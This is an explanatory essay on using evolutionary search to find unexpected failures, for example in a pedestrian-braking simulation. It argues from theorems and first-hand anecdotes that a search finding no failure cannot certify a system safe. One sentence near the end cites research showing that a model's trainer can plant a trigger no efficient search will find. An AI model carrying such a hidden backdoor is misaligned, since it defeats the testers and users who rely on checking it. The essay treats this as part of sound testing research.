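# Evolutionary search as a way to find unexpected behaviour, and why a search that finds nothing does not certify a system

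## How evolutionary search works and what is claimed for it in testing

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that look for good solutions using a process inspired by natural selection. A program scores a set of candidate solutions, makes new candidates by randomly altering the better ones or combining parts of two, and repeats the process with the new candidates. The family includes genetic algorithms and evolution strategies. People have applied these methods to many problems, including engineering design, automatic programming and game playing.

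Software testers also use evolutionary search to find failures. Each candidate is a test, such as an input to a program or a traffic scenario for a car, and a good candidate brings the system under test close to failing. The method has a reputation for finding behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, without much expert knowledge. How much confidence a long search without a failure should give depends on what the search does, though a tester who believes this reputation will be tempted to treat such a result as good news about the system.

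### The loop

Before running an evolutionary search, the user chooses a representation, which is the way a candidate is written down, and a fitness function, which turns a candidate's result into a score. The program then runs through steps that are much the same in every version. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general scheme in nine lines of pseudocode.

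The program starts with a population of candidates, usually random, and scores each one. It then selects parents, favouring candidates with better scores. It makes new candidates by crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and by mutation, which makes a random change to one candidate. The program scores the new candidates, decides which of the old and new ones to keep, and starts the next round, or generation. *Using learning of behavior to test multi-agent systems*, the web page of Denzinger's testing project at the University of Calgary, gives the usual stopping rule for tests, which is to end the loop when the tested system breaks or the time runs out.

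Dong and colleagues consider it an advantage that evolutionary search needs only the scores. It doesn't need a gradient, which is a formula for how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter. A tester who can only run the car and watch it doesn't have that formula.

### One generation of a braking test

Suppose a simulator drives a car with an emergency-braking system along a straight road at 10 metres per second. A pedestrian waits 4 metres to the side of the car's path and then crosses. Three numbers describe a scenario: how far ahead of the car's starting point the pedestrian crosses, how fast they walk, and how many seconds into the run they step out. The fitness is the smallest gap between car and pedestrian during the run. The tester wants it low, and zero means a collision. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

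| Scenario | Distance (m) | Walking speed (m/s) | Steps out after (s) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (random start) | 40 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| B (random start) | 30 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C (random start) | 50 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| D (random start) | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| E (offspring) | 30 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| F (offspring) | 46 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

In scenarios A and C the car brakes and stops well short. In B and D it drives past before the pedestrian gets near its path.

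The program selects each parent by tournament, drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one. Suppose four candidates rank B, D, A, C from best to worst. If the program draws A and C, then B and D, the parents are A and B, and D leaves no offspring even though it scored higher than A. With four candidates, the best wins a given tournament with probability 1/2, the second-best with probability 1/3, the third with probability 1/6, and the worst never wins.

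Crossover gives one child B's distance and timing and A's walking speed, which makes (30, 1.5, 1.0). The other child gets the remaining values, (40, 1.0, 0.5). Mutation then changes one number in each child. The first child's pedestrian steps out after 0.6 seconds instead of 1.0, and the second child's crossing point moves from 40 metres to 46. The resulting children are E and F in the table.

The replacement step keeps the best four of the six: E, B, F and D. The smallest gap has fallen from 2.0 metres to 0.4, and the average gap from 6.1 to 2.2. No collision has occurred yet, so the loop continues.

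Neither of E's parents was especially alarming. B's pedestrian walks too slowly to meet the car, and A's appears early enough for the car to brake. E combines A's brisk pace with B's shorter distance, and a mutation happened to improve the timing, so the pedestrian nears the car's path when the car can no longer stop. The user did not have to know beforehand that this combination was dangerous.

Real tests look much like this but with more parameters. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers of pedestrians. The search varied five parameters: the car's speed (1 to 25 metres per second), the pedestrian's starting position along the road and to the side of it, and the pedestrian's walking direction and speed (1 to 5 metres per second). It used three scores at once: the smallest gap between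 the pedestrian and the car, the smallest gap between the pedestrian and a warning area in front of the car, and the shortest time to collision. The population held ten scenarios, and the time limit was 150 minutes, chosen in consultation with PeVi's supplier.

Borg and colleagues also made a distinction that the invented example leaves out, between the search's score and the rule for what counts as a failure, which testers call an oracle. They called a scenario critical if it ended in a collision or a near miss, meaning a gap of at most 1 metre or a time to collision of at most half a second. They counted it as a safety violation only if PeVi had also failed to detect the pedestrian. The distinction matters because a pedestrian can step out so late that no brakes could prevent a collision. A search that minimises the gap will find such cases, but they are not evidence of a fault in the braking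 system.

### The standard account of why it finds surprises

The usual explanation is that the score guides the search towards the goal, using what the user knows about it, while random changes let the search try solutions the user did not have in mind.

The first candidates are random, as are the cuts made by crossover and the changes made by mutation, and selection is partly random too. Kidney and Denzinger (2006), in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS* (multi-agent systems), write that selection usually has "both a fitness-oriented and a random component". They kept seven candidates and picked each parent by drawing three at random and taking the best. If the three are distinct, there are 35 possible draws. The best candidate is chosen in 15 of them, the fifth-best in one, and the bottom two in none. A mediocre candidate can therefore occasionally pass on whatever is unusual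 about it.

Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2009), in *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, compare evolutionary search to the work of a human exploratory tester, who probes a system without a fixed script. The tester has a goal and a time budget, tries something, looks for hints of trouble in the result, and uses them to design the next attempt. In the automated version, a fitness function replaces the tester's sense of how close an attempt came to exposing a problem. Hudson and colleagues consider the crucial part of the job to be noticing small oddities and expanding them into clear misbehaviour, and they think search-based methods are the only known way to automate this even partially.

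The comparison is helpful but somewhat overstates what the program can do. A person looking for late braking may also notice that the headlights have gone out. The program's search is guided only by the number the fitness function returns, so an oddity that doesn't change that number has no effect on what the program tries next. If such an oddity occurs, someone still has to inspect the run to notice it.

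If chance were the main reason evolutionary search finds surprises, random testing should do at least as well, because it relies on chance even more. It draws each test independently from a fixed distribution and ignores earlier results. Kidney and Denzinger call random sequences "just the starting point" of their method. The explanation therefore has to include feedback as well as chance, since random changes accumulate only because the search uses the score to keep the promising ones. One can test this by removing the feedback and seeing what the search no longer finds.

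### Where the user's knowledge enters

Evolutionary search is also said to require little knowledge of the problem. Vos, describing EvoTest, a European research project on evolutionary testing that ran from 2006 to 2009, wrote that the method "relies on very few assumptions about the underlying problem". She added that search techniques can adapt in unforeseen situations, and concluded that the approach is ideal for complex systems. Michalski, a machine-learning researcher, claimed more narrowly that people can use the operators for mutation, crossover and selection "without any knowledge of the problem area". He also called the resulting search "semi-blind", because the changes themselves are random.

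Michalski's statement is true of the standard operators. In the braking example, the program swapped and shifted numbers without any information about cars. But the user's knowledge of the problem (domain knowledge) can enter in five places, including the operators, and in this example three of the other four already contained some.

The least visible choice is how to represent a scenario. The search can find surprises only among the scenarios that the representation and its parameter ranges allow. If three numbers describe a pedestrian crossing at a steady pace, the search will never produce one who stops halfway, turns back, or emerges from behind a van, however long it runs. Borg and colleagues added position and direction, but they fixed the scene to a straight urban street with a pedestrian crossing from the right. Their parameter ranges also build in human knowledge, such as the assumption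 that pedestrians move at between 1 and 5 metres per second.

The fitness function is the part of the search that draws most on knowledge of the system. Scoring by the smallest gap assumes that collisions lie next to near misses, which is plausible for a car and less obviously so for other systems. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list this miss distance as a common choice for collision avoidance. The user must still decide which points to measure between. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) covers a parking test with three parameters very close to those in the invented example: car speed, pedestrian speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to run. An earlier study had measured the distance from the pedestrian to the car's field of view, while the replication measured it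 to the front of the car. A user can also score only what the system lets them observe, so the replication dropped a score for the certainty of detection, which the parking system did not output.

Testers also use the score to steer the search away from weaknesses they already know about. In *Focusing Learning-Based Testing Away from Known Weaknesses*, Fleischer and Denzinger (2017) added a penalty for tests that resemble ones that had already exposed a weakness. *One-Size-Fits-None?*, a paper on generating tests for software, argues more broadly that progress depends on putting more domain knowledge and context into the fitness function. This recommendation is in tension with the claim that the method's strength is how little domain knowledge it needs.

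Users can build knowledge of the problem into the operators. For the braking test, a mutation could move the crossing point 5 metres further away and delay the pedestrian's step by half a second. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, these changes cancel, and it meets the pedestrian at the same stage of the crossing as before. Kidney and Denzinger built what they call targeted operators, which find the point in a sequence of actions where the score got sharply worse and change the actions just before it. Hudson and colleagues wrote an operator that required more inside knowledge. They were testing a delivery system with a component that advised vehicles about recurring jobs, and they knew that its advice depended on the pickup location but not the delivery location. Their mutation therefore gave jobs in two successive test runs the same pickup point, so that advice learned in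 the first would be wrong in the second.

The starting candidates in the example were random, but a tester could begin with scenarios from accident reports. Kidney and Denzinger mention earlier work on controllers for autonomous vehicles that began from known errors and varied them slightly. Searching near known failures is useful, but it is rather different from looking for behaviour nobody expected.

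The last component is the simulator, which contains a particular model of tyres, sensors and pedestrians. Borg and colleagues ran the same search on PeVi in two commercial simulators and found critical scenarios in both, but the conditions they identified for PeVi's failures differed between the two. The only consistent finding was that PeVi tends to violate its requirement when the car travels faster than 72 kilometres per hour. The other findings depended partly on which simulator was used.

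"Little domain knowledge" means that the user need not know what the answer looks like, but must be able to score attempts. According to a presentation by EvoSuite, a project on automatic test generation, conventional testing research involves writing a method that constructs test cases, whereas search-based testing involves writing a method that determines how good a test case is. In the braking test, the user doesn't know which scenario causes a crash, but can tell that a gap of 0.4 metres is closer to a crash than a gap of 7 metres.

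The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because failed attempts need graded scores. If the fitness function had recorded only "collision" or "no collision", scenarios A to D would all have tied and selection could not have favoured any of them. Users also seem to add more knowledge to the search as soon as they can get it. Kidney and Denzinger hoped to improve their method with more predefined structure in the candidates, more application-specific fitness functions and further operators. EvoTest combined the search with program slicing and program transformation, which analyse the code under test to shrink or reshape the search space.

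### What testers claim, and the step from failures found to safety

Three separate claims tend to travel together in this literature, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that evolutionary search finds unexpected behaviour. A typical example is *Exploratory Testing For Unwanted Behavior Using Evolutionary Learning Techniques*, which reports two case studies that each detected unwanted behaviour nobody had known about. Such reports can establish that surprises happen, but only a comparison with a simpler method can show that the evolutionary part was responsible for finding them.

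Another claim, which Vos and Michalski both make, is that the search needs little domain knowledge. Such knowledge can enter at any of the five points, so the question for a given success is how much was used and where it entered.

The remaining claim is that a search which finds nothing shows that the system is safe. Few people say this so directly. Corso and colleagues come near it when they count a system as safe if "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances has found no failure, or if the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. Hudson and colleagues say the task of testing is to establish that a system has no probable uses that lead to misbehaviour. Denzinger, from the same research group as Hudson, makes a much more modest claim on his project page, where he writes that the best testing can do is stay one step ahead of the people who want to abuse the system.

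The safety claim conflates two tasks with different logic, falsification and certification. Falsification means showing that a safety claim is false by producing a counterexample. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, f(x) is what happens under disturbance x and ψ is the safety property, so falsification looks for one x such that f(x) violates ψ. Certification here means a justified statement that no such x exists in a stated space, or that the probability of meeting one is below a stated limit. The first kind of statement covers every x in the space. The second requires a model of how likely each x is in the real world, which an evolutionary search that only looks for low scores does not use.

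In the braking example, the smallest gap recorded after one generation was 0.4 metres, so the true minimum over all scenarios is 0.4 metres or less. Certifying the system requires a reason to believe that the gap never reaches zero. More runs may find a smaller gap, but they don't provide that reason unless they cover every scenario or the tester makes an assumption about the ones they missed.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic argument, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases.

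People often quote Dijkstra's remark without its condition, which is that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, feeding in inputs and observing outputs. His remedy was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead. His *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (July 1970) repeats the remark with the same condition, and compares a program's failure to the single counterexample that refutes a mathematical conjecture. Later work on safety makes the same distinction. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that methods which prove safety properties require information about the system's internals. Corso and colleagues agree that formal verification can prove the absence of failures, but add that it often has difficulty scaling to large problems, which is why people fall back on black-box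 search.

Small spaces are an exception. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on the remark, points out that a function with finitely many inputs can be tested exhaustively. For the braking example, suppose distance runs from 20 to 60 metres in steps of 1, walking speed from 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second in steps of 0.1, and the moment of stepping out from 0 to 4 seconds in steps of 0.1. That makes 41 × 21 × 41 = 35,301 scenarios, which one computer would finish in under 25 days at a minute per run. At the same rate, five parameters with 41 values each would take about 220 years. Even the 25-day result would hold only for those grid points, in that simulator, with a pedestrian who walks at a constant speed.

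Dijkstra's argument is more damaging to blind sampling than to evolutionary search, provided the critical cases lie where the score leads. Evolutionary search concentrates its runs where the score suggests trouble, so a tiny fraction of the space might include most of those cases. This is presumably what "adequate exploration" means. But if PeVi had a fault that appeared only in an isolated pocket of scenarios, surrounded by scenarios with comfortable gaps, the score would lead the search away from it, and the tester would see the same result as for a system with no fault.

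## What theorems say about when the search succeeds

Computer scientists have proved fairly precise theorems about when following a score leads a search to its target. Some scores make evolutionary search very fast, while others make it no better than guessing, or much worse.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known theorem in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They showed that any two searches that never repeat a candidate perform equally well after the same number of evaluations, when performance is averaged over every possible score function on a finite set of candidates. The result covers both randomized and deterministic searches, and it holds for any measure of performance that depends only on the scores the search has seen.

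To see why, suppose a tester has three scenarios, A, B and C, and each either passes or fails, so there are eight possible patterns of results. One search always tests A and then B. Another tests A, then B if A failed or C if A passed. Over the eight patterns, each search produces two passes twice, a pass then a failure twice, a failure then a pass twice, and two failures twice. The second search gains nothing by reacting to the first result, because across all eight patterns the result for A carries no information about B or C.

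Under the same conditions, if A and B have both passed, a failure at C is exactly as likely as it was before any testing. Two of the eight patterns are still possible, and C fails in one of them. In a separate analysis, Wolpert and Macready hold the problem fixed and vary the search. They conclude that a search's record so far on a score function does not by itself justify any prediction about how it will do on that function later.

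A search that beats blind sampling on some functions must therefore do worse than blind sampling on the others. In *On the design and analysis of evolutionary algorithms*, Wegener (2001) complained of people claiming that an evolutionary algorithm is better than all other algorithms on average over all problems, which the theorem rules out.

Evolutionary searches repeat candidates. Wolpert and Macready count only distinct ones, but in practice each repeat uses another simulator run unless the program stores and reuses earlier results.

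### Why real problems are different

The usual reply is that real problems are not an even sample of all possible functions. Wolpert and Macready agree that this is certainly true of any class of problems a practitioner faces. On the grid of 35,301 braking scenarios from the previous section, even a score that recorded only whether there was a collision would have 2^35,301 possible patterns, a number with more than 10,000 digits, and nearly all of them would look like random noise. In a real braking test, though, moving the crossing point by a metre usually changes the gap only a little.

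The search relies on this regularity. If the 35,301 gaps from the real test were reassigned to the scenarios at random, there would be just as many collisions and near misses as before, but Wolpert and Macready note that the theorem still holds when averaging only over such rearrangements. So evolutionary search can beat blind sampling only if good scenarios lie near better ones, even when failures are common and the score has many grades.

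Which candidates are near each other depends on the operators. The fitness landscape is the pattern of scores over all candidates, where two candidates are neighbours if a mutation easily turns one into the other. If the program stores the moment of stepping out in tenths of a second, and mutation adds or subtracts one, then 0.7 and 0.8 seconds are neighbours. If it stores the number in binary and mutation flips bits, going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) in one mutation requires flipping all four bits. The landscape is therefore different, even though the car, the pedestrian and the gaps are the same.

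According to Wolpert and Macready, a search does well overall if it does well on the problems it is likely to meet. Its expected performance is the sum of p(f) × s(f) over all score functions f, where p(f) is the probability that the tester faces f and s(f) is how well the search does on it. They add that structure in a problem doesn't by itself justify any particular search. The user has to know what the structure is and choose a search that exploits it.

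This qualifies the claim that evolutionary search needs little domain knowledge. A tester who mutates scenarios in small steps assumes that similar scenarios give similar gaps. That assumption is modest and often correct, but without it the tester has no reason to prefer evolutionary search to blind sampling.

Wegener accepts that an algorithm designed for a specific problem should be better than general-purpose search if the designer understands the problem. He still thinks there are good reasons to use general-purpose search when nobody has the time, money or knowledge to design such an algorithm, or when the system is so complicated that people can learn about it only by running it, as is often the case for people who test vehicles.

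### A score that leads to the target

Evolutionary search is provably fast on some landscapes. The standard example uses the simplest evolutionary search, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, or (1+1) EA. It keeps a single candidate, a string of n bits, and makes one child per round by flipping each bit with probability 1/n. The child replaces its parent if it scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones, so the best string is all ones.

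Suppose i bits are still wrong. The chance that mutation flips one particular wrong bit and leaves the other n − 1 bits alone is

(1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1).

The second factor is never smaller than 1/e, where e is about 2.718, so this chance is at least 1/(en). Fixing any one of the i wrong bits is an improvement, and two of these events can't happen in the same round, so the chance of improving is at least i/(en). The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/i evaluations. Since the candidate never gets worse, the search waits at most once for each value of i, from n down to 1. The expected total is at most

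e × n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

For n = 20, this comes to about 196 evaluations, while blind sampling needs 2^20 on average, or about 1.05 million. For n = 40, the figures are about 465 and 1.1 trillion.

| Bits still wrong (n = 20) | Chance of improving, at least | Average wait, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 27.2 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 54.4 |

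Progress slows as the search approaches the target, and the last bit alone accounts for more than a quarter of the bound. A tester who sees the score improve quickly and then stall can't tell from this whether the search is about to succeed.

*Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes the general technique, which is to divide the candidates into levels by score and add up the waiting times. The average also describes individual runs reasonably well. For n = 20, a bound in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives a run at most a 5% chance of needing 326 evaluations or more. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) proves a lower bound on the average with the same leading term as the estimate, e × n × ln n, so the estimate is not much too high for long strings.

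The number of ones is a very easy score to optimise, because every bit contributes separately and by the same amount. Wegener reports a proof, by Droste, Jansen and himself, that the expected time still grows in proportion to n log n even if each bit has its own weight and the score adds up the weights of the ones.

Whether the parameters contribute separately to the score matters more. In the braking test they don't, since delaying the pedestrian's step can make a scenario more dangerous at one crossing distance and less dangerous at another. Wegener and Witt studied scores in which pairs of bits interact. The (1+1) EA is still reasonably fast if no weight is negative, but they constructed a score with negative weights on which it almost certainly takes longer than exponential time.

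Even if a tester could show that a search never gets stuck, the search might still not finish in a reasonable time. Wegener describes functions on which every candidate except the best has a better neighbour one bit away, yet the expected time grows exponentially in the square root of n, the number of bits. The search has to follow a very long path because a shortcut would require flipping too many bits at once.

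### Flat scores

Now suppose every string scores 0 except one, which scores 1. Until the search finds that string, every evaluation returns 0, so the scores give no information about which untried string to test next. If the special string is equally likely to be any of them, a search that never repeats a candidate needs to test about half the strings on average, whatever order it uses. For n = 20, that is about 524,000. Blind sampling with repeats needs twice as many, and evolutionary search is no better in order of magnitude.

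The braking test could have a fault like this. Suppose the scenario has a fourth parameter, the compass direction of the sun, set in steps of a tenth of a degree. At exactly one of the 3,600 values, glare blinds the camera and the car doesn't brake. At all the others, the sun has no effect on the gap. The search can still use the score to improve the distance, the walking speed and the timing, but the score contains no information about the sun until the search tries that one value.

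If every run uses a fresh random sun direction, a tester finds the right one after 3,600 runs on average, or two and a half days at a minute each. Evolutionary search can easily be slower. If each child differs from its parents by one mutated number, as in the earlier example, and all four parameters are equally likely to mutate, only a quarter of the children get a new sun direction. The average wait rises to about 14,400 runs, or ten days. Random sampling would take about 13 million runs, or nearly 25 years, to find a fault that needed two such coincidences.

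The tester could fix the landscape by also scoring how confidently the camera detects the pedestrian, provided that confidence falls gradually as the sun approaches the bad angle. But someone has to think of this, and the system has to output its confidence, which the parking system mentioned earlier did not.

Evolutionary search can sometimes cross a flat region. Wegener describes a function with a flat path of about n strings that leads from all zeros to the target. The (1+1) EA accepts children that score the same as their parents, so it moves along the path at random and reaches the end in an expected time of at most order n^3. A version that accepts only strict improvements stays where it first lands on the path and takes longer than exponential time. On another function, with side paths that end in traps, the result is reversed, and the version that accepts ties almost always fails.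 How the program treats ties can therefore determine whether the search succeeds, and the tester would need to know the landscape to choose correctly.

### Deceptive scores

A score can also lead a search away from its target. Wegener's function TRAP subtracts a point for each 1 in a string of n bits, but adds n + 1 points if all the bits are 1s. With 20 bits, the string of all 0s scores 0, a string with a single 1 scores −1, a string with 19 1s scores −19, and the string of all 1s scores +1.

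The (1+1) EA almost always moves quickly to all zeros, because each step in that direction improves the score. From there the only better string is all ones, which it can reach only by flipping all 20 bits at once. The chance of that is 1 in 20^20, so it takes about 10^26 evaluations on average. At a billion evaluations per second, this would take over 3 billion years, compared with about a millisecond for blind sampling.

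In the braking test, the smallest gap can be a deceptive score if the tester is looking for faults in the car, because collisions that no brakes could prevent score best. A fault that makes the car ignore a pedestrian it had plenty of time to see could be surrounded by scenarios in which the car stops comfortably. Selection discards those scenarios in favour of the unavoidable collisions, so the search spends less time near the fault than blind sampling would. Such deception is one reason some researchers reward candidates for being new instead of good, as in well-known experiments with robots in mazes.

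Restarting the search sometimes solves the problem. Wegener describes a score with two peaks, one at all zeros and a slightly higher one at all ones. About half of all runs climb the lower peak and would then need around n^n evaluations to escape, which makes the expected time very large even though the other half succeed within a time of order n log n. If ten short runs start from random points, the chance that they all fail is about one in a thousand. Restarts hardly help on TRAP, because almost every starting point leads away from the optimum.

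Changing the operators can also help. Another function rewards ones until only m bits are wrong, then penalises further progress until all of them are right. Mutation alone has to flip the last m bits together, which takes around n^m evaluations. Crossover can instead combine two strings whose wrong bits are in different places, as scenario E combined the useful parts of A and B. Jansen and Wegener proved that, for any fixed m, a genetic algorithm with a very low crossover rate takes time of order n^2 log n or less. Wegener presents this as the first proof that crossover can make such a difference.

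The benefit of crossover is hard to predict by intuition, though. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed a family of functions, called royal roads, to give crossover a large advantage. They later acknowledged that a simple evolutionary algorithm outperformed the genetic algorithms that relied on crossover.

### What happens on an actual program

These bit-string problems are very different from software testing, but *Automatic Software Generation and Improvement Through Search Based Techniques* (Arcuri, 2009) proves similar results for a small program that software testers have used as an example since the 1970s. The program takes three whole numbers and reports whether they can be the sides of a triangle and, if so, whether the triangle is scalene, isosceles or equilateral. The goal is to find inputs that make the program take each of its 12 branches.

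The hardest branch is the equilateral one, which needs three equal positive numbers. If each number can take n values, half of them positive, then n/2 of the n^3 possible inputs reach it. Random sampling needs 2n^2 attempts on average, or about 2.1 million when n is 1,024.

A guided search uses a score called the branch distance, which measures how close the program came to taking the desired branch. Here it is essentially the sum of the differences between neighbouring numbers after sorting. The input (40, 50, 60) scores 20, while (49, 50, 51) scores 2. Arcuri compared blind sampling with three guided searches. Hill climbing changes one number at a time, by 1. The alternating variable method also changes one number at a time, but doubles the step for as long as this helps. The third search, the (1+1) EA, works on the numbers written in binary. His theorems show how the expected time grows.

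| Search | With branch distance | Without branch distance |
|---|---|---|
| Blind sampling | n^2 | n^2 |
| Hill climbing | n | n^2 |
| Alternating variable method | at most (log n)^2 | n^2 |
| (1+1) EA | (log n)^5 | no theorem |

Removing the branch distance deprives the search of feedback but leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Arcuri writes that the search then "practically degenerates to random search". The theorems support this for hill climbing and the alternating variable method.

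They give less support to evolution itself. The fastest method in the table, the alternating variable method, uses no population, crossover or random mutation. The (1+1) EA beats hill climbing when n is large enough, but Arcuri's rough estimate of that threshold is about 5 million. In his experiments with n up to 1,024, the (1+1) EA took about 8.3n^2 evaluations according to the fitted curves, compared with 2.0n^2 for blind sampling, even though it was guided by the branch distance. The binary representation is probably part of the reason, since two numbers that differ by 1 can be many bit flips apart. A genetic algorithm with a population and crossover was far faster in the same experiments, though Arcuri did not prove a bound for it.

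Random sampling also does better than its reputation suggests, covering 10 of the 12 branches in an expected time that doesn't grow with n. One of these branches requires only that the first number be larger than the second. A random guess meets that condition about half the time, while hill climbing takes time proportional to n because it moves by 1 at a time. Arcuri suggests running random tests first and saving more sophisticated methods for the branches that remain.

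He also describes earlier work by Lehre and Yao on finding input sequences that identify a particular state of a machine. On one class of machines the (1+1) EA takes time of order n log n or less, while random search takes exponential time. Machines that work like a combination lock are hard for the (1+1) EA. There is no sharp line between easy and hard cases, because for any power k, some class of machines has a running time of n^k.

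A theorem of this kind for the system under test would turn an unsuccessful search into evidence that the system has no failures. If the search were proven to reach any existing failure within 10,000 runs with high probability, then 100,000 runs without one would suggest that none exists. But Arcuri points out that the analysis requires knowing all the optima in advance. In testing, the optima are the failures, so the tester would have to know where they could be before proving how quickly the search finds them.

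### The convergence theorem

One guarantee seems to avoid this difficulty, because it applies to every landscape. *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) studies the standard genetic algorithm, which uses crossover, mutation, and selection in proportion to score. It proves that if the program also stores the best candidate found so far, the probability that this candidate is the best possible one tends to 1 as the search continues. Without this storage, the algorithm does not converge to the best solution. It finds the best solution and loses it again infinitely often, because mutation can always destroy it.

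Mutation can change any string into any other in one step, with probability at least some positive number p. The chance of missing the target in t successive rounds is therefore at most (1 − p)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. Rudolph's proof has the same essential idea but uses the theory of Markov chains, which describes random processes whose next state depends only on the current one.

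A long search that finds no failure does not show that there is none, because p, the probability of the least likely jump, can be tiny. For the (1+1) EA with 20 bits, that jump flips every bit and has probability 20^−20, or about 1 in 10^26. Using this bound, guaranteeing a 95% chance of success on every landscape would take about 3 × 10^26 evaluations, or around 10 billion years at a billion evaluations per second.

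There are only 2^20 strings of 20 bits, so a program could try them all. If the evolutionary search made that many evaluations, the bound would guarantee only a 1 in 10^20 chance of success. Blind sampling also converges, and its bound is far better because each draw has a 1 in 2^20 chance of hitting the target. About 3.1 million draws are enough for a 95% chance of success.

Rudolph himself regarded convergence as a minimal requirement but wrote that knowing about it is "not of practical interest", because one can enumerate a finite search space in finite time. Arcuri likewise notes that convergence gives very little information about whether an algorithm is useful.

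The bound is very pessimistic for most landscapes. When the score counts ones, the same search needs fewer than 200 evaluations on average. But a tester who wants to rely on the smaller number has to show that the landscape is easy to search, and the convergence theorem doesn't help with that. Wegener also observes that, because the function is unknown, one never knows when the search has reached the optimum. In the braking test, a collision would show that the search had succeeded, but if there are no collisions to find, the smallest gap just stops improving, as it also does when the search is stuck.

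### Limits on any search

A better score or better operators can fix many of these problems, but any search is limited in what it can establish about a program from its behaviour. Arcuri illustrates this with the triangle program, which should return 0 for no triangle, 1 for scalene, 2 for isosceles and 3 for equilateral. The inputs (5, −2, 3), (4, 3, 6), (9, 9, 16) and (3, 3, 3) cover all four answers. A program that simply returns a + b − c is correct on every one of these inputs, but given (5, 5, 5) it returns 5, which isn't a possible answer.

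For any finite list of tests that doesn't cover every input, one can write a program that behaves correctly on the list and wrongly on the inputs it leaves out.

Reasoning from the program's internal structure, as Dijkstra recommended, is not a general solution either. Rice's theorem (1953), which Gumbau Mezquita (2026) restates in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it does.

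The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever finishes. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and then does something unsafe if P finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether the new program is safe could also tell whether P finishes, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every P.

Gumbau Mezquita draws much broader conclusions about general AI from this, but the theorem is compatible with a good deal of verification. It rules out a single method that works on all programs, while people can and do prove particular programs correct. It also assumes an unlimited range of inputs or running times, so it does not apply to a fixed finite system such as the braking test on its grid. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that single finite systems are decidable but notes that the computation can be too large to carry out.

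Someone may also hide a fault on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a trigger in it that no efficient search will find without a secret key.

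## First-hand reports of surprising results

Theorems about evolutionary search apply to specified fitness landscapes, but testers rarely know what theirs looks like. The method's reputation rests at least as much on stories its users tell one another about robots and programs that did something nobody had planned as it does on theorems. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published what they believe is the first collection of these stories, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

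### How the collection came about

The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, their term for evolution that runs inside a computer. They received 90 submissions, picked a "greatest hits" collection, and made the contributors of the chosen submissions co-authors of the paper. The published version contains 32 anecdotes, most of them first-hand, about the work of more than 50 researchers.

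The anecdotes fall into four groups. In the first, the fitness function did not match what the experimenter wanted. In the second, the search exploited a bug in the software or hardware. The third contains valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenter expected. The fourth contains unplanned resemblances to nature, such as self-copying programs that became parasites of other programs.

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations based on intuition, experience or theory. They call a result creative if it is both original and effective. Surprise therefore depends partly on the observer. Effectiveness also depends on how it is measured, since a design can get a perfect score on the fitness function and still be useless to the engineer who wrote that function.

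### Loopholes in the score

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher, used evolutionary search to design a controller that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt supplied a simulator of the landing and a score that rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected slow progress over many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

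Feldt could find no bug in the search, so he suspected the simulator. A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too large for that space can wrap round and start again from zero. An unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, so 65,536 becomes 0 and 70,000 becomes 4,464. The evolved controllers produced a force too large for the calculation, which Feldt had not foreseen. The simulator sometimes recorded this force as zero and therefore calculated no stress.

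He realised that people could also use this kind of search to find bugs deliberately. According to Lehman and colleagues, the episode led to his ideas about using evolution to test software, and later researchers counted this work among the beginnings of search-based software engineering.

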